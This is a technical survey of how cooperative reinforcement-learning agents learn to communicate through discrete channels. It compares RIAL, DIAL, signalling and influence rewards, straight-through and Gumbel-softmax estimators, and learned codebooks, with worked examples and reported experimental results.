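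In one version of RIAL, each agent trains its own network and treats the others as part of the environment. In the other, all agents share one network, and each receives an index number that identifies it.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, had already tested these ingredients on a riddle about hats. Prisoners stand in a line, and each sees the red and blue hats in front but not their own. Starting from the back, they take turns guessing the colour of their own hat. The first to answer can use "blue" to mean that the number of blue hats ahead is even, so that everyone else can work out their own colour. With three or five prisoners, the trained agents' answers agreed with this strategy every time. Agreement fell to 79.6% with eight prisoners and about 53% with twelve, close to the 50% expected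 from guessing. In the test with ten prisoners, the agents did worse when they did not share a network.

### Gradients through a noisy channel

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the other method, uses real-valued messages during training. The sender's network outputs a number m for each bit, and a component that Foerster and colleagues call the discretise/regularise unit processes it in one of two ways:

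- in training, the receiver gets Logistic(m + noise), where the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and Logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1;
- at execution, the receiver gets 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the corridor, the speaker needs two bits, so it has two outputs. If these are 1.2 and −0.9 and the noise adds 1.1 and −1.6, the listener receives 0.91 and 0.08 in training, and the bits 1 and 0 at execution. Sixteen symbols would take four outputs under this scheme, compared with sixteen in RIAL.

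Because the messages are real numbers during training, the gradient of the listener's error can pass back through them to the speaker's network, as it can with vectors. The speaker learns whether each number should have been higher or lower to reduce the listener's error, including errors many steps later. In RIAL, by contrast, the speaker learns only from the team's reward.

### Why the sender's error averages to zero

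An appendix by Foerster and colleagues uses a very small game to show why the difference matters. Agent 1 sees a random digit s₁, agent 2 sees a random digit s₂, and each digit is 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends one bit, then agent 2 chooses action a₂, which is 1 or 2. The team's reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a₂),

which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 can win every time if it knows s₁, and can only break even if it does not.

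Before the agents have a code, agent 2's action has nothing to do with the message. Whatever agent 1 saw and whatever it sends, the reward is then equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its expected learning error for message m is

Q(s₁, m) − E[r] = 0 − 0 = 0.

This is the same for both messages, so on average the updates push agent 1 nowhere.

In DIAL, agent 1's update is instead the average of

(Q(s₂, m, a₂) − r) × ∂Q/∂m × ∂m/∂θ,

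where Q is now agent 2's estimate and θ stands for the weights of agent 1's network. The error changes sign from case to case, but so can the slope ∂Q/∂m, and their product need not cancel. To see this in numbers, suppose agent 2's untrained network happens to compute Q = ε · m · (−1)^(s₂ + a₂), with ε a small positive number and m centred on zero. Since Q is close to zero, the error is close to −r. When agent 1 has seen s₁ = 0, the four possible cases are these:

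| s₂ | a₂ | Reward r | Slope ∂Q/∂m | −r × slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −ε | −ε |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | ε | −ε |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ε | −ε |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −ε | −ε |

The rewards add up to zero, but the last column has the same sign throughout. When s₁ = 1, every reward changes sign and the last column becomes ε. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises agent 1's message for s₁ = 0 and lowers it for s₁ = 1, and the message begins to encode s₁. If ε were negative, the same process would produce the reverse code. The random initial weights therefore determine which of the two equally good codes the agents learn.

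The argument does not hold if ε is exactly zero, because agent 2 then ignores the message entirely and the gradient vanishes too. The zero for RIAL also lasts only until agent 2 starts to combine the message with its own digit. Once one message makes an even s₂ + a₂ more likely than the other does, agent 1 gets more reward from one message than from the other and can learn from reward alone.

### Prisoners and a light bulb

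Foerster and colleagues compared RIAL and DIAL, with and without a shared network, on the switch riddle. Each day a warden picks one of n prisoners at random and takes them to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on, may switch it, and may announce that everyone has now visited the room. The bulb is a one-bit channel that only the day's visitor can read or set. The team receives 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if nobody makes one in time. Episodes lasted at most 4n − 6 days, which is six days for three prisoners and ten for four.

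The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of prisoners. After t days an agent has one of 3ᵗ possible histories, because each day it is either outside the room, inside with the light on or inside with the light off. With four options for each history, each agent has 4^1,092 possible policies when there are three prisoners and 4^88,572 when there are four. All four agents together have 4^354,288. The paper gives 4^88,572 as the size of the whole problem, but by its own formula that figure covers only one agent.

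With three prisoners, all four methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL with a shared network was the fastest. Its agents used the bulb's two positions to record whether one or two different prisoners had already entered, which is all that a prisoner entering from the third day on needs to know.

With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best, and DIAL with separate networks performed about as well as RIAL with a shared network. RIAL with separate networks could not beat agents that had no channel at all. A conference reviewer of the paper by Foerster and colleagues noted that even the best method fell short of the optimum with four prisoners, despite training for roughly ten times as long as with three, and doubted that it would scale. Tests with only three and four agents are a narrow basis for a general claim about either method.

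A shared network helps here because every prisoner both sets and reads the bulb. With shared weights, a change in how one prisoner sets the bulb applies to all of them, so they have one code to learn instead of several. Agents with separate networks may succeed without learning a common code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate, but in 40% of the experiments the two partners used the signals in exactly opposite ways.

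### Two games with handwritten digits

The other two tasks use images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees a digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then picks one of two actions. One part of an agent's reward, worth ±2, depends on whether the partner's digit is odd or even, and another, worth ±1, depends on the partner's colour. An agent that learns the partner's parity can earn 2 on average, while one that learns only the colour can earn 1. Knowing both would still give an average of 2, because a single action often cannot satisfy both parts. One bit is therefore enough if it encodes parity, but the agents may settle on encoding colour instead.

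In multi-step MNIST, the agents see grey digits, exchange one bit per step for five steps, and must name each other's digit at the end. The last bit arrives too late to use, which leaves four bits to identify one of ten digits. Any code that gives each digit a different four-bit string would work, and there are about 29 billion such codes. The agents receive no reward until the final step.

DIAL with a shared network learned both games, and in the multi-step game its agents learned a complete binary code for the ten digits. RIAL learned nothing in the multi-step game, and in the colour game its performance fluctuated around codes that were only locally good. Without a shared network, DIAL did not reach the best code in either game. These results fit the derivation well, because the colour game has the same kind of reward, in which good and bad outcomes cancel out until the agents have a code,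 and the multi-step game adds a delay that RIAL has to overcome by trial and error.

### How much information the noise lets through

Agents that train with real numbers and then have to use bits might come to depend on information that the bits cannot carry. Another reviewer of Foerster and colleagues' paper asked whether this mismatch would hurt performance. The noise in the channel is meant to prevent the agents from depending on such information.

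The logistic function rises from 0.01 to 0.99 over a range of inputs roughly 10 wide. For the listener to tell two inputs apart reliably, Foerster and colleagues require them to be six standard deviations (σ) apart, which is 12 when σ = 2. That leaves room for only one value at each end. Their more detailed calculation shows that when σ is above 2, only two values remain distinguishable and the channel carries about one bit. They used σ = 2 in every main experiment except multi-step MNIST, where σ was 0.5.

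Noise also changes the message less when m is far from 0. Noise between −2 and 2 can move the message anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88 if m is 0, but only between 0.98 and just under 1 if m is 6. Training therefore pushes the sender toward large positive or large negative outputs, which the listener can tell apart despite the noise. In the switch riddle, training with noise split the outputs into two groups, one for each bit, while outputs trained without noise clustered around the middle, where a threshold at zero would separate them badly.

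When agents can send fewer bits during execution, they have more to gain from packing extra information into real-valued messages during training, so they need more noise to prepare them for the discrete channel. Foerster and colleagues varied the length of the multi-step digit game. With two steps, agents can communicate only one usable bit, far too little to distinguish ten digits. Agents trained with σ = 0.5 used in-between values to send more, and when execution reduced those values to bits, their score fell to about 70% of its training level. With five steps, the agents had the four bits they needed, and their score did not fall. Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax methods address the same mismatch between training and execution by letting gradients pass while the agents already send symbols.

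### What gradients require

Passing gradients between agents requires a single training process that holds all their networks and runs them as one connected system. A laboratory can easily do this when it trains a fleet of identical robots in a simulator. The requirement is an obstacle for agents that keep learning after deployment, and for two companies whose vehicles must communicate but who will not give each other access to their software. Sharing one network among all agents has a similar drawback, because every agent must then be a copy of the same program.

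Agents can also learn messages without gradients from their partners or a shared reward signal for the code. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) builds on work in which agents play a naming game and come to share symbols for what they observe, with no central training. Each agent in *Dreamer-CPC* learns both its messages and a model of its surroundings from its own observations. The messages describe what the agent perceives, which may not be what its partner needs to know.

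### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's independent agents and discrete symbols, and added a term to each agent's training objective to get communication started. The speaker's term rewards positive signalling, which means sending different symbols in different situations. One measure of this is the mutual information between the symbol m and everything the speaker has experienced, x:

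I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The mutual information is high when the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall, but can be predicted from what it has seen. Maximizing this directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the gradients become infinite as the speaker's choices become fully predictable, and that no continuous path connects some of the good policies. They therefore maximized

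λ H(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²,

which asks for even use of the symbols and a moderate amount of randomness in each situation, typically half the maximum. For a speaker with four symbols, that is one bit out of two.

The listener's term rewards positive listening, which means acting differently after different messages. A second output learns to predict the listener's action probabilities if it had received no messages, and the term is the sum of the absolute differences between these and its actual action probabilities. For example, the corridor's listener might choose each room with probability 0.25 without a message. If it chooses room 2 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1 after hearing B, the sum is 0.9.

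Neither term measures whether communication helps with the task. A speaker can score well by reporting its own position when the listener needs to know where the goal is, and most ways of reacting to a meaningless symbol hurt performance. The terms only make one agent's behavior regular enough for the other to learn from, and the agents must still learn from the ordinary reward which messages and responses are useful.

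In the first test, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. The speaker had 20 symbols and the listener had 19 possible answers. A correct answer earned a reward of 1. Without communication, the best possible average reward is 0.1, and Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if it ended above 0.2.

The second test, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps. Treasure lies at the bottom of one of four tunnels. One agent, the finder, can locate it quickly but never reach it, while the other, the collector, can reach it but would have to search tunnel by tunnel. The finder sends one of five symbols at each step. New treasure appears whenever the collector picks up the old one. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition and counted a run as good if its reward was above 13, the highest that any pair without a channel achieved.

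| Added term | Good runs, summing digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Mean reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also used the digit game to calculate how much each agent could gain from the channel during training. With the signalling term, the listener's potential gain rose first, followed by the speaker's. The listening term reversed this order. This is good evidence that the terms work by breaking the mutual dependence between signalling and listening, rather than by improving learning generally.

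The added terms are less effective at finding the best code than at getting communication started. In Treasure Hunt, good runs averaged 14.67 without any added term and 15.41 with both, so most of the improvement came from having more runs in which communication started. In the median run with both terms, the finder reported only whether there was treasure in the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three.

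*Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) found the same need for help in a different grid world, where the baseline agents learned no useful code without a signalling term. The speaker saw the whole map, while the listener could see only one square in each direction and had time to explore only one of two paths.

### Rewarding influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward the speaker for changing what others do. At each step, agent k receives

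cₖ = Σⱼ KL( p(aⱼ | mₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ),

summed over the other agents j. The first probability is agent j's policy given k's symbol, and the second is its policy averaged over the symbols k might have sent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. If a listener in the corridor would otherwise choose among the four rooms evenly, and the symbol B sends it to room 2 with certainty, the speaker earns 2 bits of influence. The speaker's total reward for its symbols is a weighted sum of this and the reward from the environment.

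The experiments used groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which each agent collects apples for itself but the group does better if its members show restraint. The agents have separate and partly conflicting rewards, so these games are not Dec-POMDPs. The conflict makes useful signals harder to establish, because a listener has reason to distrust a speaker whose interests differ from its own.

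Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents whose symbols were trained only on the environment's reward, and they collected more apples for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting trained the symbols on the influence reward alone. Jaques and colleagues argue that a symbol can influence listeners only if it helps them, because listeners act only for their own reward and can ignore a useless message. In support of this, agents that others influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence was rare, exceeding its average in fewer than one step in ten.

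Eccles and colleagues tested an influence reward, but the agents did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs of the digit game, and their performance in Treasure Hunt did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest this is because the symbols that most influence a given listener need not bear any relation to what the speaker sees. As long as the listener kept reacting, a speaker that chose symbols at random could be as influential as one that reported what it saw. In the digit game, the listener never started reacting, so there was no influence to reward.

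The method also requires the speaker to have access to its partners' networks during training, because calculating a symbol's influence requires the listener's policy. Jaques and colleagues showed that an agent can instead learn a model that predicts its partners, but they tested this only for influence through visible actions, not symbols.

### Reward-only learning in 2025 and 2026

Learning signals from reward alone is still common. According to *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), most of the work it surveys on speaker-and-listener games trains both sides with REINFORCE or a related actor-critic method. REINFORCE makes choices more likely when reward follows them. In one image-classification game the paper describes, independent agents did poorly compared with a DIAL-style system. Kapoor and colleagues say that treating messages as actions makes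 learning inefficient and often leads to inferior policies.

A communication channel can add very little to performance. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025), two agents had to occupy different goals on a six-by-six grid, and each sent one bit per step. When the agents could see only nearby squares, they succeeded in 31.9% of episodes choosing their own bits and in 30.3% with every bit fixed at 0. Agents that sent a summary of a simulated plan did far better, but their messages could carry more than one bit, so the comparison does not isolate the learning method.

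In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) removed this ambiguity by giving every sender the same four symbols. They trained pairs of simulated robots with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and ran each condition 25 times. One robot in each pair knew the value of a hidden variable with four possible values, and the other had to act on it. In one task, a drone saw which sector held the goal and a ground vehicle had to drive there, much as in the corridor. In another, two robot arms carried a bar to a target that only one of them could see.

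| Sender | Drone and vehicle | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.000 | 0.494 |
| RIAL: symbols as actions | 0.998 | 0.691 |
| Gradients through a learned table of symbols | 0.983 | 0.562 |
| Gradients through a variant of DIAL's noisy unit | 0.998 | 0.486 |
| Code written by the experimenters | 0.999 | 0.936 |

The figures are average success rates. A silent vehicle learned to stand still, although a scripted vehicle that drove to a single sector would have succeeded 24% of the time.

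RIAL solved the drone and vehicle task almost perfectly, so the earlier conclusion that reward-only learning fails is too broad. A version with the signalling and listening terms of Eccles and colleagues reached 0.931, but the task was easy enough that RIAL did not need them. In the two-arm task, RIAL was the only learned method that clearly did better than no communication. Its lead over the gradient methods is uncertain because results varied widely between runs, but they show no sign of the advantage that DIAL had in 2016. Chauhan and Bera did not test the signalling and listening terms on the two-arm task, where they might have mattered more.

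One possible reason for the difference is that silent arms already succeed about half the time. A receiver that does fairly well alone has little reason to attend to symbols that are still nearly random, just as the listener in the unequal corridor keeps walking to room 1.

Chauhan and Bera then gave the robot arms a receiver that had already learned to use the experimenters' code, and let the sender learn from scratch by gradients. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. The same four symbols could evidently carry a good code, and the code persisted through further training, so they conclude that the learners' difficulty is discovering one. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret because these runs also inherited trained movements and had twice as many training steps in total. Giving the learning algorithm a critic with access to all the agents' information did not help, as the learned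 code reached 0.531 in 11 runs.

Stopping training too early can also make a learnable channel look like a failure. In one set of experiments, the sender used a single symbol for everything until about 2 million steps, and one channel's success rate rose from 0.38 to 0.98 by 13 million steps.

Another solution to this circular problem is to fix the code before the listeners start to learn. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first trains a teacher that sees all agents' information, and uses its action values to decide which situations should share a symbol. It sorts the sender's observations into 12 types and checks all 611,501 ways of dividing these into four groups, one for each symbol. It then trains a network to send these symbols and freezes it, so the code doesn't change while the listeners learn. In seven of eight navigation settings, this method earned more reward than five recent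 communication methods. Like DIAL, it depends on central training, because the teacher needs every agent's observations.

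## Methods for training through a discrete channel

Turning a network's output into a bit blocks the gradient between the listener and the speaker. If the speaker's network produces the number x, the channel carries

m = H(x), where H(x) is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The slope of the step function H is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it is infinite. Choosing the highest-scoring of several symbols has the same problem, because a small change in one score usually doesn't change the choice.

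Researchers avoid this problem by replacing H with a smoother function during training. Some methods send that function's output to the listener. Others send a 0 or 1 and use the smoother function only to calculate the gradient.

### Sending a bit and borrowing a slope

The straight-through estimator (STE) keeps the message discrete during training. The speaker sends H(x), but the training algorithm calculates the gradient as if the speaker had sent x, so it treats the slope of H as 1. For example, if x is 0.3, the listener receives 1. If a larger message would have reduced the listener's error, the algorithm raises x. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) traces the idea to 1993 work on recurrent networks with discrete activations.

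Gumbel-softmax works for any number of symbols. The speaker's network gives each symbol i a probability πᵢ. If we add a separate random draw gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ, the largest sum belongs to symbol i with probability exactly πᵢ. Picking the largest sum has no useful slope, so the method replaces it with

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ),

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the result favours one symbol. Suppose the speaker in the corridor gives A a probability of 0.7 and the other three symbols 0.1 each, and the random draws are 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.4. With τ = 1, the listener receives the blend (0.56, 0.29, 0.05, 0.10). With τ = 0.1, A's share rises to 0.998. In the straight-through form of Gumbel-softmax (ST-GS), the listener receives a plain A, and only the gradient comes from the blend.

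*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) uses Gumbel-softmax in place of DIAL's noisy logistic unit, because that unit produces only bits and the agents needed a larger alphabet.

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) applied the straight-through idea to DIAL's discretise/regularise unit (DRU). The resulting method, ST-DRU, adds normally distributed noise n to x, sends the resulting bit, and takes the gradient from the logistic function. For a single bit, the five methods are as follows.

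| Method | Message in training | Function that supplies the slope | Message at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| STE | H(x) | x | H(x) |
| DRU | Logistic(x + n) | Logistic(x + n) | H(x) |
| Gumbel-softmax | Logistic((x + g₁ − g₂) / τ) | Logistic((x + g₁ − g₂) / τ) | H(x + g₁ − g₂) |
| ST-DRU | H(x + n) | Logistic(x + n) | H(x) |
| ST-GS | H(x + g₁ − g₂) | Logistic((x + g₁ − g₂) / τ) | H(x + g₁ − g₂) |

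Vanneste and colleagues write the Gumbel-softmax entries as a softmax over two probabilities, Logistic(x) and 1 − Logistic(x). The logarithm of their ratio is x, which gives the shorter forms in the table. During training, Gumbel-softmax and the DRU are nearly the same, apart from the temperature and the shape of the noise. They differ more at execution, where Vanneste and colleagues' Gumbel-softmax keeps its noise, so an agent with an output of 1.8 still sends 0 about 14% of the time.

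### The gap between training and use

A listener may be trained on messages that differ from those it receives at execution. Without noise, a logistic unit turns speaker outputs of 0.3 and −0.3 into about 0.57 and 0.43 during training, but at execution the same outputs become 1 and 0. A listener that has learned to tell 0.57 from 0.43 has never received either bit. The DRU's noise gradually closes this gap by pushing the speaker's outputs away from zero. With the three straight-through methods, the listener receives actual bits from the start of training.

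In some tasks, training with continuous messages and rounding them only afterwards does little harm. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, trained a sender to describe an object, image or sentence so that a receiver could find it, or its category, among several candidates. They scaled each number in the message to between 0 and 1 and rounded it to one of a few evenly spaced levels. In one version they rounded during training, using straight-through gradients, and in the other they rounded only after training. Across four games, the two versions differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point.

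Those messages usually had 100 numbers with ten levels each, so rounding removed little information that the receiver needed. Training without rounding did worse when Carmeli and colleagues used fewer levels. In a game with 10,000 synthetic objects, messages of 50 numbers gave the best accuracy at every number of levels, including two, if training included rounding. Without rounding in training, they needed more than four levels to do so. Leaving rounding out of training therefore does less harm when the channel has spare capacity, which a channel with four symbols seldom has.

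### Biased gradients

A gradient estimator is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true gradient. The STE is biased because it computes the message with one function and uses the slope of another. Suppose the listener's error is (m − 0.4)². Sending 0 gives an error of 0.16 and sending 1 gives 0.36, so the speaker should send 0. But when it sends 1, the slope of the error is 1.2, and the algorithm lowers x until the message becomes 0. There the slope is −0.8, so the algorithm raises x again. The speaker keeps switching between the two messages because the algorithm uses only the slope at the current message and never compares the two errors.

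ST-DRU and ST-GS are biased for the same reason, since they also send a bit but differentiate a smoother function. The plain DRU and plain Gumbel-softmax are biased for a different reason. Their gradients are correct for the blended messages that the listener receives in training, but the team will not use those messages at execution.

Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues argue in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (2020) that biased estimators lack the convergence guarantees of unbiased ones and usually need extra tuning, such as a schedule for lowering the temperature. Their encoding, in which both agents use the same random noise, gives unbiased gradients through a discrete channel. Policy-gradient methods that learn signals from reward alone, such as REINFORCE, are also unbiased, but their estimates vary so much from sample to sample that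 learning can take far longer. A biased estimator that usually points in roughly the right direction may well be the better choice, but only experiments can show whether it is.

### Five methods on the same tasks

Earlier work had tested each method with a different learning algorithm on different tasks. Vanneste and colleagues tested all five with the same algorithm, a version of DIAL in which each agent has one network for actions and a smaller one for messages. For harder tasks they used COMA-DIAL, which replaces DIAL's Q-learning with COMA. COMA has a centralized critic that estimates how much better an agent's action was than the alternatives. They ran every method five times in each test.

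In the matrix tasks, each agent receives a number and broadcasts one message. Every agent then says whether all the numbers are the same, as they are half the time. The team earns one point for each correct answer. In the easy version, three agents receive numbers from 0 to 3, which take two bits to encode. In the hard version, five agents receive numbers from 0 to 255, which take eight bits.

The other tasks involve moving to landmarks, with rewards based on distance. One has a speaker, a listener and three landmarks. In another, both agents move and each sees only its partner's target. In the last, one speaker guides several listeners to the same target. The scores below are average returns over the final 10% of training, and higher is better.

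| Test | STE | DRU | Gumbel-softmax | ST-DRU | ST-GS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy matrix task (maximum 3) | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.94 | 2.91 |
| Hard matrix task (maximum 5) | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| Matrix task with channel errors (maximum 10) | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.89 | 9.91 | 9.84 |
| Speaker and listener, DIAL | −32.2 | −22.3 | −21.5 | −30.0 | −24.2 |
| Speaker and listener, COMA-DIAL | −23.5 | −13.1 | −14.1 | −13.3 | −15.2 |
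| Two agents that both speak and listen, COMA-DIAL | −15.1 | −14.4 | −15.6 | −13.8 | −16.2 |
| One speaker, several listeners, COMA-DIAL | −26.8 | −29.3 | −19.6 | −19.5 | −26.8 |

The STE did best in both error-free matrix tasks. In the hard one, it came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the others began to improve only after 15,000 and took more than 60,000 to peak. Vanneste and colleagues attribute this to the size of the speakers' raw outputs. With the STE, the average output stayed below 0.5 in absolute value, which is enough when only the sign matters. The other methods add noise, so a small output produces an almost random bit. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, ST-DRU sends an output of 0.3 as a 1 only 56% of the time. Listeners could learn little until the outputs had grown. The average outputs eventually reached about 1.8 to just over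 2.

Reducing the noise and making the logistic function steeper would speed things up, but only to a point, because in the limit the function becomes a threshold again and the gradient disappears.

### When the channel makes mistakes

In the test with errors, Vanneste and colleagues gave ten agents a number that was either 0 or 1 and three bits to send it with. Half the time, the environment flipped one of the bits at random. The agents can correct for this by sending 000 for one number and 111 for the other, so that at least two bits always arrive correct.

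Every method except the STE learned a usable code. With the DRU and ST-DRU, channel errors could not turn any message for one number into a message for the other. With the two Gumbel methods, errors could do this to a few messages, which fits the noise that these methods keep at execution. The agents trained with the STE scored 5.14, about what ten agents would score by guessing. They sent the same message for both numbers, so their messages would have carried no information about the number even without channel errors.

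Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise in the other methods helped speakers try different messages, while the STE has no way to explore. The ST-DRU result supports this, since ST-DRU is essentially the STE with noise and a logistic slope, but they did not test the noise and slope separately.

The remaining failures occurred in tasks with moving agents. In the speaker-and-listener task, some STE runs did not reach the goal even with COMA-DIAL. With several listeners, a team can score about −30 without communicating, and the DRU, STE and ST-GS did not average much better. Results for all three also varied widely, with some runs coming close to the goal and others failing completely.

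Vanneste and colleagues conclude that ST-DRU was the only method that did not fail in any test, and recommend it for most uses. The table gives weaker support for this than they suggest. Under plain DIAL, ST-DRU scored −30.0 in the speaker-and-listener task, well behind the DRU's −22.3, so it was not always close to the best. Gumbel-softmax counts as a failure mainly because it scored 2.69 out of 3 in the easy matrix task, where guessing would score 1.5. In the task with several listeners, it nearly matched ST-DRU, while three other methods did badly. An earlier version of the comparison, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022), found no overall winner and recommended the DRU, ST-DRU and ST-GS.

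With five runs per method, the small differences in the table mean little, but the STE's collapse under channel errors is much too large to be due to chance. A designer who wants the STE's speed should check that the speaker is using more than one message.

### Ten outputs or 1,024

Besides a method for estimating the gradient, a designer has to choose how the network represents a message. A ten-bit message can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values. A network that chooses among these values as separate symbols needs 1,024 outputs, while one that sets each bit separately needs ten. For a 40-bit message, the first network would need about 1.1 trillion outputs and the second would need 40.

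In *Simultaneous Policy and Discrete Communication Learning for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Freed, Sartoretti and Choset (2020) proposed a policy that chooses each bit of a message independently, for agents that learn their messages from reward. They also derived an unbiased policy-gradient estimator whose message term has lower variance than usual. In a navigation task that required robots to exchange information, both changes sped up learning and led to better final policies. The researchers then ran the learned policies on physical robots.

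Independent bits can express any fixed code, because each message is a setting of every bit, but they restrict how the speaker can explore. For example, a speaker cannot try only 00 and 11, each half the time, because two independent fair bits also produce 01 and 10.

A long message is still hard to learn when the policy sets each bit separately. Freed and colleagues studied channels with unknown noise and compared their gradient method with a policy that learned to set 40 independent bits from reward. Two robots moved on a ten-by-ten grid, and each could see only its partner's goal. Naming one of the 100 squares takes about 6.6 bits. The 40-bit policy learned far more slowly than the gradient method, and it failed completely when the channel flipped 10% of the zeros and 5% of the ones. One likely reason is that training had to adjust all 40 bits using a single reward, though the task did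 not need most of them.

The number of available symbols also affects comparisons between methods. Carmeli and colleagues found that Gumbel-softmax did far worse than rounded messages in the game with 10,000 objects. But in the version with one-word messages, the Gumbel-softmax sender had at most 100 symbols, too few to give each object its own message. It used 58 different messages for 1,000 test objects, while the rounding sender used 1,000. When the Gumbel-softmax sender could combine several symbols, it used 948 different messages, but its accuracy with many candidates was still low, which points to a problem with training as well as capacity.

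### Symbols with neighbours

Networks usually represent a choice among K symbols as a one-hot vector, a list of K numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. With four symbols, A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). Any two one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, √2, so the representation cannot show that two symbols have similar meanings. If A and B stand for neighboring rooms, their vectors are as far apart as those for rooms at opposite ends of a corridor.

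A learned codebook replaces one-hot symbols with K trainable vectors. If both agents keep a copy of the codebook, the speaker can send just the index of its chosen vector, which still takes only log₂ K bits. One-hot symbols already give the listener something similar, because the first layer of its network turns each symbol into a column of learned weights, and similar symbols can end up with similar columns. The codebook mainly adds a representation that speaker and listener share.

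Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, had a speaker choose a symbol with Gumbel-softmax and send the matching learned vector. In a task with nine landmarks, the reward depended on the listener's distance from the target, so confusing two neighbouring landmarks did little harm. With noise added to the vectors, the median reward was −100 for learned vectors and −132 for one-hot ones. Without noise, it was −65 and −66. In a task with landmarks at random positions, learned vectors scored −113.6 and one-hot vectors −111.8, while continuous messages did better, at −97.8.

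In the same paper, Tucker and colleagues state that one-hot vectors are optimal under normally distributed noise if all symbols are equally likely, all mistakes are equally bad and there are as many symbols as dimensions. Their criterion is to maximise the sum of squared distances between vectors whose entries lie between 0 and 1. With four symbols, however, the vectors (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) have a larger sum, 16 over the six pairs compared with 12 for one-hot vectors. Neither result matters much for a built-in channel that delivers the symbol's number intact.

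The choice of symbol can also depend on the codebook itself. In the method of Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, the speaker's network produces a random vector z close to a learned mean, and the speaker sends the nearest codebook vector c. Finding the nearest vector has no useful slope, so the method uses a straight-through gradient there. Two further terms,

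‖sg[z] − c‖² + 0.25 ‖z − sg[c]‖²,

keep the codebook and the network together. Here sg tells the algorithm to treat a quantity as fixed. The left-hand term moves the codebook vector towards the network's output, and the right-hand term moves the output towards the codebook vector. A small change in what the speaker sees can then move z across a boundary to a neighbouring symbol, whereas the scores behind a one-hot choice have no such neighbours.

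Tucker and colleagues tested this on the task with landmarks at random positions, using 9 or 100 symbols. At any given amount of information per message, agents using their codebook earned more reward than agents using one-hot symbols or the vectors from the 2021 method. Increasing the number of symbols from 9 to 100 brought the codebook's reward close to that of continuous messages but helped the other two methods much less. The training objective for every speaker had the same additional terms, which reward messages that let a decoder reconstruct the speaker's observation and penalize messages for carrying more information. Rewarding reconstruction generally made learning faster with every kind of message.

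The codebook also tended to place messages with similar meanings close together. In a game about colours, a workshop version by Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, compared the distance between two messages with the perceived difference between their colours. The squared correlation was 0.97 for the codebook and 0.76 for one-hot symbols. The one-hot figure is probably this high because colours that share a symbol have a message distance of zero and tend to be alike. RGMComm instead groups observations by the similarity of their action values.

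### A codebook with 16 entries

Codebooks can collapse, which means the speaker uses only a few of the available symbols. This happens because a vector that is never the nearest one receives no updates. *VQEL* (2025), a codebook method for language games, counters this by expiring vectors that have fallen out of use.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, trained four agents on a search-and-rescue task in a 20-by-20 grid, in which each agent sees a five-by-five area. The agents communicate using a codebook of 16 vectors, each containing 64 numbers. Storing the codebook takes about 4 kilobytes, but sending one vector takes 4 bits. A separate part of each agent's network, the gate, controls whether the agent sends a message. Farooq and Iqbal reported that fewer than 5% of the codebook's entries went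 unused.

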